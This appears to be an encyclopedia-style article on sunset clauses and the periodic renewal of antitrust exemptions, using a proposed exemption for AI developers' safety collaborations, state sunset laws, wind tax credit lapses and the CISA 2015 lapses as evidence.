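# Sunset Clauses and Periodic Reauthorization of Antitrust Exemptions for Fast-Moving Technology

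## Antitrust exemptions and laws that expire

Antitrust law, known outside the United States as competition law, limits what rival companies may agree among themselves. An *antitrust exemption* shields specified cooperation among competitors from some or all antitrust liability. Congress has written several exemptions with an end date. Unless it passes a new law in time, the protection stops and ordinary antitrust law applies again. Temporary exemptions have let companies share warnings about cyberattacks and let colleges agree on how to measure a student's financial need. In 2026, AI developers began asking for an exemption that would cover safety agreements among rivals. An end date is hard to choose for a fast-moving technology, because a collaboration may need more than five years and the technology may change greatly well before then.

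### What rivals may not agree on

The core of US antitrust law is section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Breaking it is a felony. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts do not apply section 1 literally. They judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and ordinarily agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*. Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court will not consider justifications for it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies these tests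 to AI developers. Felstead points out that section 1 requires an agreement, so it does not cover a developer that decides alone to hold back a model. If two developers promise each other to hold back their models, they have made an agreement, and a court could treat it as a limit on output.

A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but developers can't count on that.

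### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal antitrust cases. It shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). State attorneys general can sue under their own states' antitrust laws and, on behalf of their residents, under federal law. According to the FTC, most antitrust suits come from businesses and individuals seeking damages. The US government counted 844 new private cases in federal district courts in 2014, in its submission to the OECD's *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015). Over the preceding decade, the yearly number had ranged from under 500 to over 1,300.

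Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, anyone injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation recovers three times the damage (*treble damages*), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Congress meant the multiple to make expensive litigation worth bringing and to deter violations that public enforcers might miss.

Other rules increase the legal risk further. Customers with small individual losses can join in a class action, often with a lawyer whose fee is a share of any winnings. Cartel members are also jointly and severally liable, according to the US submission to the OECD, so each can owe all the damages the group caused. Suppose four companies agree to delay a product and a jury puts the customers' loss at $50 million. Trebling raises the damages to $150 million before legal fees, and a company with a tenth of the sales could have to pay all of it. Most states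 also let indirect buyers sue, which federal law ordinarily does not. A clinic that uses software built on a delayed AI model might qualify.

A recent case shows that such a suit can start with little evidence. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The heads of rival developers publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and they want treble damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI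 slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relies on public statements and press coverage and cites no leaked documents. The plaintiffs use Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The plaintiffs may not win, but a company's general counsel has to advise before anyone knows, and even a successful defense can take years of litigation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports testimony from the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify *distillation*, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it at all, which he attributed to antitrust concerns. However, the article's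 writers had developed a legislative proposal on the subject, and companies have commercial reasons to keep secrets from each other whatever the law is. The testimony is therefore decent evidence that lawyers are cautious, but weaker evidence that their caution is the main obstacle to collaboration.

### What an exemption changes

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Alder's testers find that its newest model can coach a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon, and they suspect that Birch's model can too. Alder might tell Birch what it found and how to test for it, or the two might agree that neither will release its model for three months while both work on safeguards.

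Telling Birch about the danger leaves both companies free to compete, and a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. Agreeing to the delay is legally riskier because it keeps two competing products off the market. An exemption could cover the warning alone, or the delay as well. It would change what happens if somebody sues, but would not require either company to cooperate.

How much an exemption changes depends on its wording. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) compares two existing models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research by requiring courts to use the rule of reason and limiting a winning plaintiff to actual damages instead of triple. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not help with the three-month delay. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA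 2015) goes further for the exchanges it covers, which "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. Congress can also write an exemption as an *affirmative defence*, so the accused company must prove that it met the conditions. Alder would then need records showing why it talked to Birch and what they discussed.

Agencies can offer weaker protection than a statutory exemption. The Justice Department can issue a *business review letter* stating its view of a proposed arrangement, and both it and the FTC can publish general guidance. These reduce the risk of a case by the federal government, but they don't prevent a subscriber class action or a suit by a state attorney general, as Just Security notes. The risk of those suits is the main practical reason for wanting a statute.

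Many antitrust specialists still dislike exemptions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about AI for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, though many welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily. The Trump administration dismissed the AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an effort to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

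An expiry date is one possible answer to both complaints, that the exemption will serve the companies and that it will go stale.

### The vocabulary of expiry

A *sunset clause* ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature acts. Gersen (2007) observed in *Temporary Legislation* that such laws make up a significant portion of what Congress deals with. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions*, for example, catalogs health measures with sunset dates.

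Suppose an exemption for Alder and Birch expires on September 30, 2031. A new law that extends it is a *reauthorization*, which can also narrow the exemption or add conditions. If the new law changes only the date, it is a *clean extension*. If September 30 passes with no new law, the exemption is in *lapse* until Congress renews it. Congress might later make the renewal retroactive, but Alder's lawyers cannot know during the lapse whether it will.

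September 30 is also the last day of the federal budget year. When Congress has not agreed on a budget, it usually passes a *stopgap*, a short-term law that funds the government for some weeks or months. Members often attach brief extensions of unrelated expiring laws. If an antitrust exemption is extended this way, its survival depends on the budget talks rather than on what members think of the exemption.

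A *savings clause* keeps protecting conduct that took place before the law expired. Antitrust suits can come late, because Title 15 gives private plaintiffs four years to sue. If Alder warned Birch in August 2031, a plaintiff could sue in 2034, long after the exemption had expired. A savings clause would preserve Alder's defence. If the law had none, Alder would have to argue that an expired law still protects it, and a careful lawyer might start discouraging the calls to Birch well before the expiry date.

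People who praise sunset clauses often mean more than an expiry date. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for Congress, found that sunset measures typically combine a threat of termination, which forces the legislature to act, with a framework for reviewing how the program has performed. An expiry date alone provides only the threat, so Congress may review the exemption before renewing it or may extend the date without a review.

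### The statute, the permission and the agreement

When an antitrust exemption is said to "expire," that can mean more than one thing. Some exemptions automatically protect companies that meet their conditions. Others require an official to approve each agreement, so the statute, the approval for a particular agreement, and the agreement itself can each expire.

Suppose Congress passes a five-year exemption for AI safety agreements, starting on January 1, 2028, and lets the Justice Department approve individual agreements for three years at a time. Alder and Birch take until mid-2030 to work out a plan to test each other's models before release and hold back any that fail. They sign for eight years because they expect the danger to last.

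| What ends | Who can renew it | End date |
|---|---|---|
| The statute | Congress | December 31, 2032 |
| The permission | The Justice Department | June 30, 2033 |
| The agreement | Alder and Birch | June 30, 2038 |

The two companies are fully protected until the statute expires at the end of 2032. Their permission lasts six months longer, but whether it still protects them during that time depends on how Congress drafted the savings clause. A clause that saves only *past* conduct would not cover a model they hold back in March 2033. From July 2033 they have no permission, though their contract runs for another five years.

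Even if Congress extended the statute to 2037 with no other changes, the permission would still expire in June 2033, and the Justice Department would have to decide whether to renew it. Congress would be deciding whether the country should have such an exemption, while the department would be deciding whether this agreement between these two companies still deserves one. A short permission under a long statute means the department reviews the agreement often without putting the whole system in doubt. A long permission under a short statute has roughly the opposite effect, if the savings clause lets the permission outlive the statute.

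The protection companies need also depends on the kind of cooperation. A savings clause is enough to protect Alder's warning to Birch, because the act is over once the warning is given. But a promise to hold back unsafe models for eight years needs protection for as long as the companies keep it.

### Two predictions about expiry dates

The hopeful prediction is that expiry forces review and weakens *capture*, the bending of a law or agency to serve the firms it is meant to govern. The idea dates back at least to the 1930s, when William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told President Roosevelt that every agency should be abolished within ten years of its creation because the industries it regulated would otherwise capture it. McMurtry retells the story and reports that Roosevelt roared with delight but did not act on the suggestion.

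A sunset clause would shift the burden of winning votes from an exemption's critics to its supporters. Critics of a permanent exemption need a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature to repeal it, but when an exemption has a sunset clause, its supporters need the same to renew it. They have to explain what the companies did with the protection, and critics can demand changes in exchange for their votes. Supporters of sunset reviews quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* consider the threat of expiration necessary because Congress otherwise reviews programs only sporadically.

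A more pessimistic view is that expiry mostly produces uncertainty and repeated lobbying. Critics in the same Congressional Research Service report expect so many mandatory renewals to overwhelm Congress, making its reviews perfunctory. Firms that benefit from an exemption have a strong reason to lobby at each renewal, while the scattered customers who might lose from it have much less. Politicians may come to like expiry dates because they allow *rent extraction*, the use of a threatened loss, such as an expiring benefit, to draw support or money from those who would lose. In *Lasting Legislation*, the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar (2011) argued that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and listed disrupted planning among their drawbacks. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, replied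 that her argument was compelling for tax law but that she had extended it too far, and that whether a sunset is the better choice depends on the setting.

American states have used sunset laws widely, mostly for agencies, and the results offer some support to both advocates and critics. By 1982, 36 states had a sunset law. By 1990, 12 of them had stopped using it, which a study cited by McMurtry attributed to the cost of the reviews, heavy lobbying by vested interests and disappointment at how few agencies closed, among other problems. The same study credited sunset reviews with some terminations and many reforms. Antitrust exemptions differ from agencies because they have no staff or budget to cut, and the companies they protect have the most to lose when they expire.

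The most direct evidence on exemptions is what Congress did when they were due to expire. The hopeful prediction is more credible if legislators held hearings on how firms had used the protection, then narrowed it, added conditions or deliberately let it end. Repeated extensions without changes, especially ones attached to stopgap bills, support the gloomier view, as do unintended lapses. If firms kept cooperating as before during a lapse or as a deadline approached, uncertainty about renewal did little harm. Lobbying and campaign money that rise before each deadline would point to rent extraction.

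Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Congress may pass a clean extension without reviewing the exemption, or after a careful review that found nothing to fix, so the hearings and reports behind a vote matter as much as the text. A reauthorization full of improvements also does not prove that the deadline produced them, because Congress amends permanent laws too. To judge the deadline's effect fairly, exemptions that expire should be compared with those that never had an end date or that lost one.

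## What research says about temporary laws

Very little research on temporary laws concerns antitrust exemptions. Most of it deals with tax breaks, or with state agencies that close unless the legislature renews them. The main exception is the 2007 *AMC Final Report* by the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a twelve-member body that Congress set up to review the antitrust laws. The commission recommended that Congress put an end date on every exemption, old and new.

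### An end date for every exemption

The commission counted about thirty exemptions and held hearings on three of them, which cover insurance, ocean shipping and exports. It heard no compelling justification for any of the three. It blamed the spread of exemptions on the imbalance between organized firms and scattered customers. One study it cited found that in states that still regulated trucking, antitrust immunity had raised prices by about 12 percent for loads too small to fill a truck. A trucking company would fight to keep that increase, but someone who buys a sofa pays only a little more for delivery and is unlikely to write to Congress about it.

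The commission observed that Congress rarely revisits an exemption after passing it. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which lets American exporters form joint associations, was still law in 2007, although only six companies were registered under it and a newer law with much the same purpose had more than eighty certificate holders. The commissioners agreed more easily on general principles than on particular repeals. Only four of the twelve specifically called for ending Webb-Pomerene and three other exemptions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran, Commission Urges* (2007).

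Under the commission's plan, each exemption would end after a set period unless Congress voted to renew it. The commission did not specify how long that period should be. Before the vote, the FTC would report on whether the exempted conduct could break antitrust law at all and on how the exemption affected competition. The FTC's chairman warned that such studies would take a lot of resources. Congress would also hold hearings, and the exemption's supporters would carry the burden of proof. The FTC report is probably the more important half of the plan, because it would give Congress new facts to vote on.

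The commission also opposed granting exemptions merely to give firms legal certainty, because hundreds of thousands of businesses manage antitrust risk every day. It did not want Congress to pass doubtful exemptions on the theory that a later Congress could reconsider them.

If exemptions should never exist to provide certainty, the complaint that an end date takes certainty away is much weaker. That reasoning works well for ocean carriers, who wanted protection for arrangements that would have made their own operations more efficient. It works less well for companies that might delay a profitable product to keep other people safe, because they gain little from cooperating and a modest legal risk could stop them.

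### How a minority can keep an exemption alive

Supporters of end dates have long argued that laws are hard to repeal. Gersen recounts a debate in the First Congress over whether a law imposing import duties should expire. Some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison also wanted an end date, and their side won.

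Gerry's point is stronger today because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Even if 55 senators, most of the House and the president want to repeal a permanent exemption, the other 45 senators can keep the bill from reaching a vote. If the president opposes repeal, the exemption is even safer, since 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto. The exemption's defenders may not need any of these votes, because a committee chair can leave the bill off the schedule.

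With an end date, the 55 senators who oppose an exemption can let it expire by doing nothing, while the 45 who support it need 15 more votes to renew it. But a minority can still prevail, because if 55 senators favor the exemption, the 45 who oppose it can block its renewal. The end date shifts the advantage from a minority that supports an exemption to a minority that opposes it. People who think most exemptions are harmful have reason to welcome that shift, but it should concern anyone who thinks a particular exemption protects the public.

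Congress could also make repeal easier without setting an end date. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) examined devices lawmakers have used to get around gridlock, including procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster. Congress could leave an exemption in force indefinitely but allow a simple majority to end it after a critical FTC report. Companies would face less risk of an accidental lapse, though repeal would still be possible.

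### What lawmakers can learn by waiting

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that Congress is likely to make mistakes when it first legislates on something new. An end date makes it decide again when it knows at least as much as before, and usually more. The second decision is most valuable where the initial uncertainty was greatest. If the first decision was probably right, the second mostly takes up time and gives opponents another chance to end a good law.

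He compares this with venture capital, where investors release money to a young company in stages. The founders know more about the company than the investors, and they have to keep showing results to get the next payment. Similarly, companies that lobby Congress often know more than Congress does. If these companies must come back in five years, legislators they misled to win the first law could refuse to pass the second.

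Gersen also expects temporary laws to help when public alarm about a new danger exceeds what the evidence supports, because the alarm can fade before Congress makes a lasting commitment. Kysar replied in *Lasting Legislation* that people underreact to new dangers as well. They resist a certain loss now more than an uncertain loss later, so they may reject a precaution worth taking. She also doubted that legislators could choose the right expiration date. In theory a law should end when it starts to do more harm than good, but Congress can't easily predict when that will be.

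Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, applied the learning argument to new technology in *Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2015). Regulators often have to write rules for a new product before anyone knows how people will use it, and permanent rules preserve their early guesses. Ranchordás recommended sunset clauses together with experimental rules, which a regulator tries out for a limited time and then evaluates. She has also argued that temporary rules can be compatible with legal certainty, since people can plan around a known end date. That argument is fair when the law does end on that date, but less convincing when people expect a renewal and don't know whether it will arrive on time.

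Ginsburg et al., in a legal analysis that uses a temporary smoking ban in Champaign as its case, list other drawbacks of temporary laws. People may face switching costs twice, once to adapt to the new rule and again to go back. The laws may also be of lower quality, because legislators may take less care over something that will soon expire.

Gersen concedes that better information is useless if legislators ignore it, and that a temporary law can produce misleading evidence. If the law offers a benefit, firms may rush to collect it before the deadline, which makes the law look more effective than a permanent version would be. If using the law requires costly changes, firms may hold back, which makes it look useless. Either effect could lead Congress to make the wrong decision about renewing the law.

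### Why a short term can raise lobbying

*Money for Nothing* (1997), by the economist and lawyer Fred McChesney, sets out the theory of rent extraction, which holds that politicians can collect money for not doing harm as well as for granting favors. Economists had mostly focused on payments for favors. Under McChesney's theory, politicians might propose a tax on an industry, receive campaign contributions from it, and then drop the proposal. An expiry date creates the same pressure without anyone having to make a threat.

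Suppose an exemption is worth $1 million a year to Alder, the hypothetical AI developer, and that Alder values each year at 90 percent of the year before. A permanent exemption is then worth $10 million (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). In Gersen's notation, the total is *v*/(1 − *δ*), where *v* is the annual benefit and *δ* is the discount factor. The first five years are worth about $4.1 million.

If the exemption is permanent, Alder only has to worry about repeal. If the chance of repeal is 2 percent, Alder's expected loss is $200,000, and it has no reason to spend more than that to prevent it. Under a five-year exemption, Alder loses another five years of protection if Congress does nothing at the deadline. It could rationally spend up to $4.1 million to win renewal and would face the same choice five years later, so lobbying rises near each deadline.

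Total lobbying doesn't necessarily rise as a result. Alder would have paid up to $10 million for a permanent exemption. Gersen argues more generally that firms should pay less for a benefit that lasts less long. In the example, paying $4.1 million every five years forever has the same present value as a single $10 million payment at the start. But Gersen notes that the total could rise for a different reason. Temporary laws cost less to obtain, so smaller groups that could never have afforded a permanent favor may start asking for temporary ones.

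*Lasting Legislation* offers several reasons why the two amounts might not balance in practice. Campaign finance law caps what a donor can give at one time, so a politician can collect more in installments. Companies that focus on this year's earnings may overvalue short-term benefits. Lobbyists also gain from repeated deadlines. One said that with temporary tax provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" when a staffer asked why the recurring tax breaks were not permanent.

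These quotes are anecdotes. The research tax credit is more informative, and it offers evidence both for and against rent extraction. Congress had renewed the credit for nearly three decades when President Obama proposed making it permanent. Senate Republicans sent him a letter asking for an extension and improvements instead, which is consistent with rent extraction. In 2015, however, Congress made the credit permanent, giving up whatever its members had been gaining from the deadlines.

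### Why so many tax breaks expire

Most of the evidence for rent extraction comes from tax law, where Congress has an unusual reason for using short terms. Orszag and Gale (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, found that expiring tax provisions had traditionally been minor. That changed with the large tax cut of 2001, which Congress scheduled to end in 2010. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen tax provisions were due to expire, according to *Lasting Legislation*. A congressional list from 2010 had 251.

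Much of the increase comes from budget rules. Members of Congress are supposed to offset the cost of a tax cut, and a cut that officially ends in a year or two looks cheaper than a permanent one. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, described the practice as a way to enact what is really permanent law. He argued that the resulting uncertainty gave legislators opportunities to extract rents from lobbyists. By 2014, Congress had neither made permanent nor repealed more than fifty tax provisions, leaving them in what *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014) calls a "tax abyss".

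An antitrust exemption costs the Treasury little or nothing, so Congress has no accounting reason to give it a short term. Kysar recommended a presumption against temporary laws that is stronger where budget rules explain the end date and weaker for emergencies and experiments. A first exemption for a new technology is closer to an experiment, so her case against temporary laws applies less strongly to it.

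### Whether Congress looks again

Expiry dates get laws onto the agenda. In 1992, according to research that Gersen cites, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. An aide on the House Interior Committee gave the example of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. It was about to expire, and the industry was waiting for Congress to act. "So, that's our agenda and it's big," the aide said. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson similarly argued in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012) that Congress spends much of its limited time on business it cannot easily put off, including laws that are about to expire.

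In Gersen's examples, Congress renewed some temporary laws, rewrote others and let others expire once they were on the agenda. It kept renewing a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. It let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services end in 1992. It rewrote much of the Superfund law on toxic waste when renewing it in 1986. In late 2005, it gave the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act a three-month extension while members argued, and it renewed most of them the following March. The ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 after heavy lobbying in an election year.

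Gersen concluded that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm for temporary laws. His examples show that Congress sometimes reviews expiring laws, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often it does so carefully. He knew of no comprehensive study comparing temporary laws with permanent ones.

### State reviews with a staff and a schedule

Several states have tried to guarantee the review as well as the vote. In Texas, an agency that is due to expire first evaluates itself. Sunset Advisory Commission staff then analyze it themselves, and the commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, reform or abolish the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes.

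The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed 13 state entities in 2024 and 2025, and that the legislature adopted about three quarters of the funding and statutory changes the commission proposed. The estimated savings were $135 million over five years, bringing the total since 1985 to $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar the state gave the commission.

That is a good return on a small office, but the savings are estimates, with no comparison to what Texas would have spent without a sunset law. The $135 million comes to only $27 million a year, in a state that spends more than $150 billion. The legislature may also spend the savings on something else. The figures support the claim that regular reviews find waste, but they provide little evidence about whether expiry dates shrink government.

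Sunset laws have achieved less in other states. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that such laws had abolished only trivial regulations. But a study of Tennessee found that its law led legislators to review agencies more. Even so, 33 states had some kind of sunset review law in 2010, according to a Mercatus Center table, although review was discretionary in six. Florida dropped its law in 2011.

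*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) estimates how sunset laws affected the economies of US states, using data from 1963 to 2022. Its main method, difference-in-differences, compares how a state's economy changed after it adopted a sunset law with how other states' economies changed over the same period. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the paper also uses synthetic controls, which combine several states into an artificial comparison state that resembled the adopter before the law.

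*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's Archbridge Institute summary, reports that real GDP per person was about 27 percent higher, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. The gains tended to taper off after about five years, which Quandt attributes to early reviews clearing out a backlog of low-value agencies. Only four states adopted sunsets for individual rules rather than whole agencies, so evidence on sunsets for rules is limited. Tennessee stood out among the four, with a gain of about $3,000 a person.

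The headline figure of a 27 percent gain over ten years is very hard to believe. It means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which would roughly double the normal American rate. Agency reviews that save a few million dollars could not plausibly do that. More likely, some of the states that adopted sunset laws in the 1970s and 1980s were about to grow quickly for other reasons. The study's own checks support this explanation. The average effect became meaningfully smaller when Quandt and Jones left out states without a good match, and some groups of adopting states showed losses.

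Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, whose *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* urges states to adopt such laws. The study is still worth considering, but an independent replication would be useful. Its more modest conclusion, that sunsets do little unless termination is a real possibility, fits the rest of the evidence better than the 27 percent figure does.

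Some newer designs give the renewal decision to agencies. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to put expiry dates on certain energy regulations, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025). An agency can extend a regulation as often as it likes, for up to five years at a time, but only after taking public comments on the regulation's costs and benefits.

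In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes adding a check by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, who would compare a regulation's actual costs and benefits with the agency's predictions. Manns recommends a pilot study first, which seems sensible given how little anyone has measured.

### Eight licenses in forty years

Occupational licensing is a harder test for sunset reviews than agency budgets are. A state that licenses barbers, for instance, makes it illegal to cut hair for money without the state's permission. Supporters say this protects customers, but it also keeps out competitors, so current license holders have good reason to defend the law.

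Many state sunset laws covered licensing boards. *The De-Licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), by Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, identified eight cases in about forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Reviewers had recommended ending more licenses, but legislatures usually declined. Even a repeal might not last. Alabama abolished its barber licensing in 1983 and brought it back thirty years later.

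The count leaves out cases in which a review made a license easier to get or discouraged a legislature from creating a new one, and some of the licenses that survived may have been worth keeping. Still, eight is very few given how many occupations the states license. A formal review and an expiry date were usually not enough to overcome an organized group that wanted to keep its protection.

### The wind-power collapses

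If legislatures usually renew temporary laws, the harm from expiry dates may come from waiting for renewal. The best-known example is the federal production tax credit for wind power, which Congress created in 1992. It pays a wind farm's owner a fixed amount for each unit of electricity the farm produces in its first ten years. For a long time, developers qualified only if they finished building before the credit expired, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse before renewing it.

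American developers added about 1,700 megawatts of wind capacity in 2001 but only about 400 in 2002, after the federal tax credit for wind power expired at the end of 2001. Almost the same thing happened after the credit expired at the end of 2003. The largest drop followed the shortest gap, when Congress renewed the credit in the first days of January 2013, almost as soon as it had run out. New capacity fell from about 13,000 megawatts in 2012 to about 1,100 in 2013. A wind farm takes many months to plan, and developers had spent 2012 hurrying to finish projects instead of starting new ones.

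These figures show a strong effect on timing, but they overstate the effect on total building because some of the farms in each boom would otherwise have been built a year later. Gersen described this rush to collect an expiring benefit. The credit also applied to the whole country at once, so there is no control group. But the same pattern after several separate deadlines makes coincidence an unlikely explanation.

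The usual explanation for the collapses is that wind farms were unprofitable without the credit. Merrill Jones Barradale offered another in *Impact of Public Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* (2010). A developer normally needs a long-term contract to sell its electricity before it can build, and the price in that contract depends on whether the farm will get the credit. Construction stops while renewal is uncertain because both sides have reason to wait: the developer doesn't want to promise a low price that assumes the credit, and the utility doesn't want to lock in a high price that assumes no credit.

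If Barradale's explanation is right, the collapses do not prove that wind power was uneconomic without the credit. Developers and utilities could have started negotiating on the new terms if Congress had ended the credit for good. Barradale's explanation and the usual one can both be partly true, and the construction totals alone can't show how much each contributed. The 2013 collapse counts against the simplest version of the usual explanation, because the credit was available for nearly the whole year.

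### Which findings apply to antitrust exemptions

The wind figures are a poor guide to the *size* of the effect because a tax credit pays money, while an exemption removes a legal risk. Every new wind farm loses a known sum when the credit lapses, but a group of companies that loses an exemption only might face a lawsuit, and it might win. For Alder and Birch, a lapse would threaten a joint delay much more than it would threaten a warning.

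A wind farm that qualified for the credit in time kept its ten years of payments whatever Congress did later, so a lapse stopped new projects but not existing ones. An antitrust exemption would protect existing collaborations in the same way only if its savings clause covered agreements still in progress.

Barradale's explanation applies to Alder and Birch better than the construction totals do, because the two companies would also be negotiating over something whose value depends on Congress, and the more cautious one could hold up the whole plan. If that is the main problem, the timing of renewal matters more than the length of the term. Both companies could plan around a decision made a year before the deadline, even a refusal, but not around a renewal that comes on the last night.

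Licensing is the closest comparison for the politics of renewing an exemption. Both licenses and exemptions protect existing firms at almost no cost to the government, and the firms know exactly what they would lose. The licensing record suggests that Congress would often renew a profitable exemption even after a critical review. The Texas savings came from running agencies more efficiently, so they are much weaker evidence about those politics. Texas is more useful as an example of a permanent office that conducts reviews on a schedule. Congress has no such office for antitrust exemptions, and the FTC report that the commission wanted would be the nearest substitute.

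Rent extraction should depend on how much money an exemption makes for the firms it covers. If it lets them restrict output and raise prices, they will lobby hard for renewal, and politicians can profit from the deadline. If it only lets them exchange safety warnings, most of the benefit goes to the public, and the firms have little reason to spend money defending it. The exemptions most worth keeping could then be the most likely to expire, unless a government agency or someone else outside the industry pushed for renewal.

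Gersen's learning argument applies only if the exemption produces useful evidence. Wind farms are easy to count, but private warnings between competitors leave no public record unless the law requires one. A short term can also make the evidence misleading. Alder and Birch would hesitate to build a shared testing laboratory under an exemption with two years left. A reviewer who then found that hardly anyone had used the exemption might wrongly conclude that nobody needed it.

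## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act: lapses and short extensions

CISA 2015 lets companies warn each other about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Congress gave it a ten-year term, let it expire in September 2025, and has since extended it for periods of between ten weeks and eight months. Few antitrust exemptions have lapsed while technology companies were using them every day, so its two lapses are unusually useful evidence.

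### What the act protects

Suppose a bank's security staff notice that several break-in attempts come from one internet address. If they send the address to other banks, those banks can block it within minutes. The address is a *cyber threat indicator*, technical information that helps people recognize an attack. The act also covers *defensive measures*, such as a filter that stops the attack.

Under the U.S. Code, the antitrust exemption covers private companies that exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or that help each other investigate or stop an attack. It does not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or swapping price information and customer lists, so it would not protect two banks that discussed overdraft fees on a security call.

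The antitrust exemption is one of several protections in the act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) also lists protection from lawsuits over sharing and an exemption from federal and state disclosure laws. An electric company that tells the government about a weakness in its control system, for example, does not want a stranger to obtain the report through a Freedom of Information Act request. The act also restricts how regulators can use what companies share. In return, companies have to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

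Privacy was the Senate's main concern when it debated the act in 2015. Recent inspector general reviews have not found anyone sharing personal information in violation of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The protection is automatic, so the act has no separate permission that could outlive the statute.

### The end date and the savings clause

Section 1510 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code contains both clauses. The first originally put the act in force "during the period beginning on December 18, 2015 and ending on September 30, 2025".

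The second is a savings clause. Under it, "the provisions of this subchapter shall continue in effect" for "any action authorized by this subchapter" that "occurred before the date" of expiry, and for information obtained through such an action.

A bank that shared a malicious address in September 2025 can therefore still rely on the exemption if it is sued over that in 2028. The clause does not protect a bank that first shared one on October 2, 2025. The clause is less clear about a bank that received an address in September and forwarded it in October. The information keeps its protection, but forwarding it is a new act, which a cautious lawyer would probably treat as unprotected.

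Much threat sharing happens through continuous, automatic feeds between computers. A company that kept its feed running after September 30 was sharing new data each day without the act's protection.

### Four deadlines in fifteen months

| Date | What happened | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 | The act became law | September 30, 2025 |
| September 30, 2025 | The act expired | None |
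| November 12, 2025 | The law that reopened the government revived the act | January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | The act expired again | None |
| February 3, 2026 | A funding law renewed the act retroactively | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap extended the act before it could lapse | December 11, 2026 |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) cites guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency showing that the act's protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Both lapses began when government funding ran out and ended with the law that restored funding.

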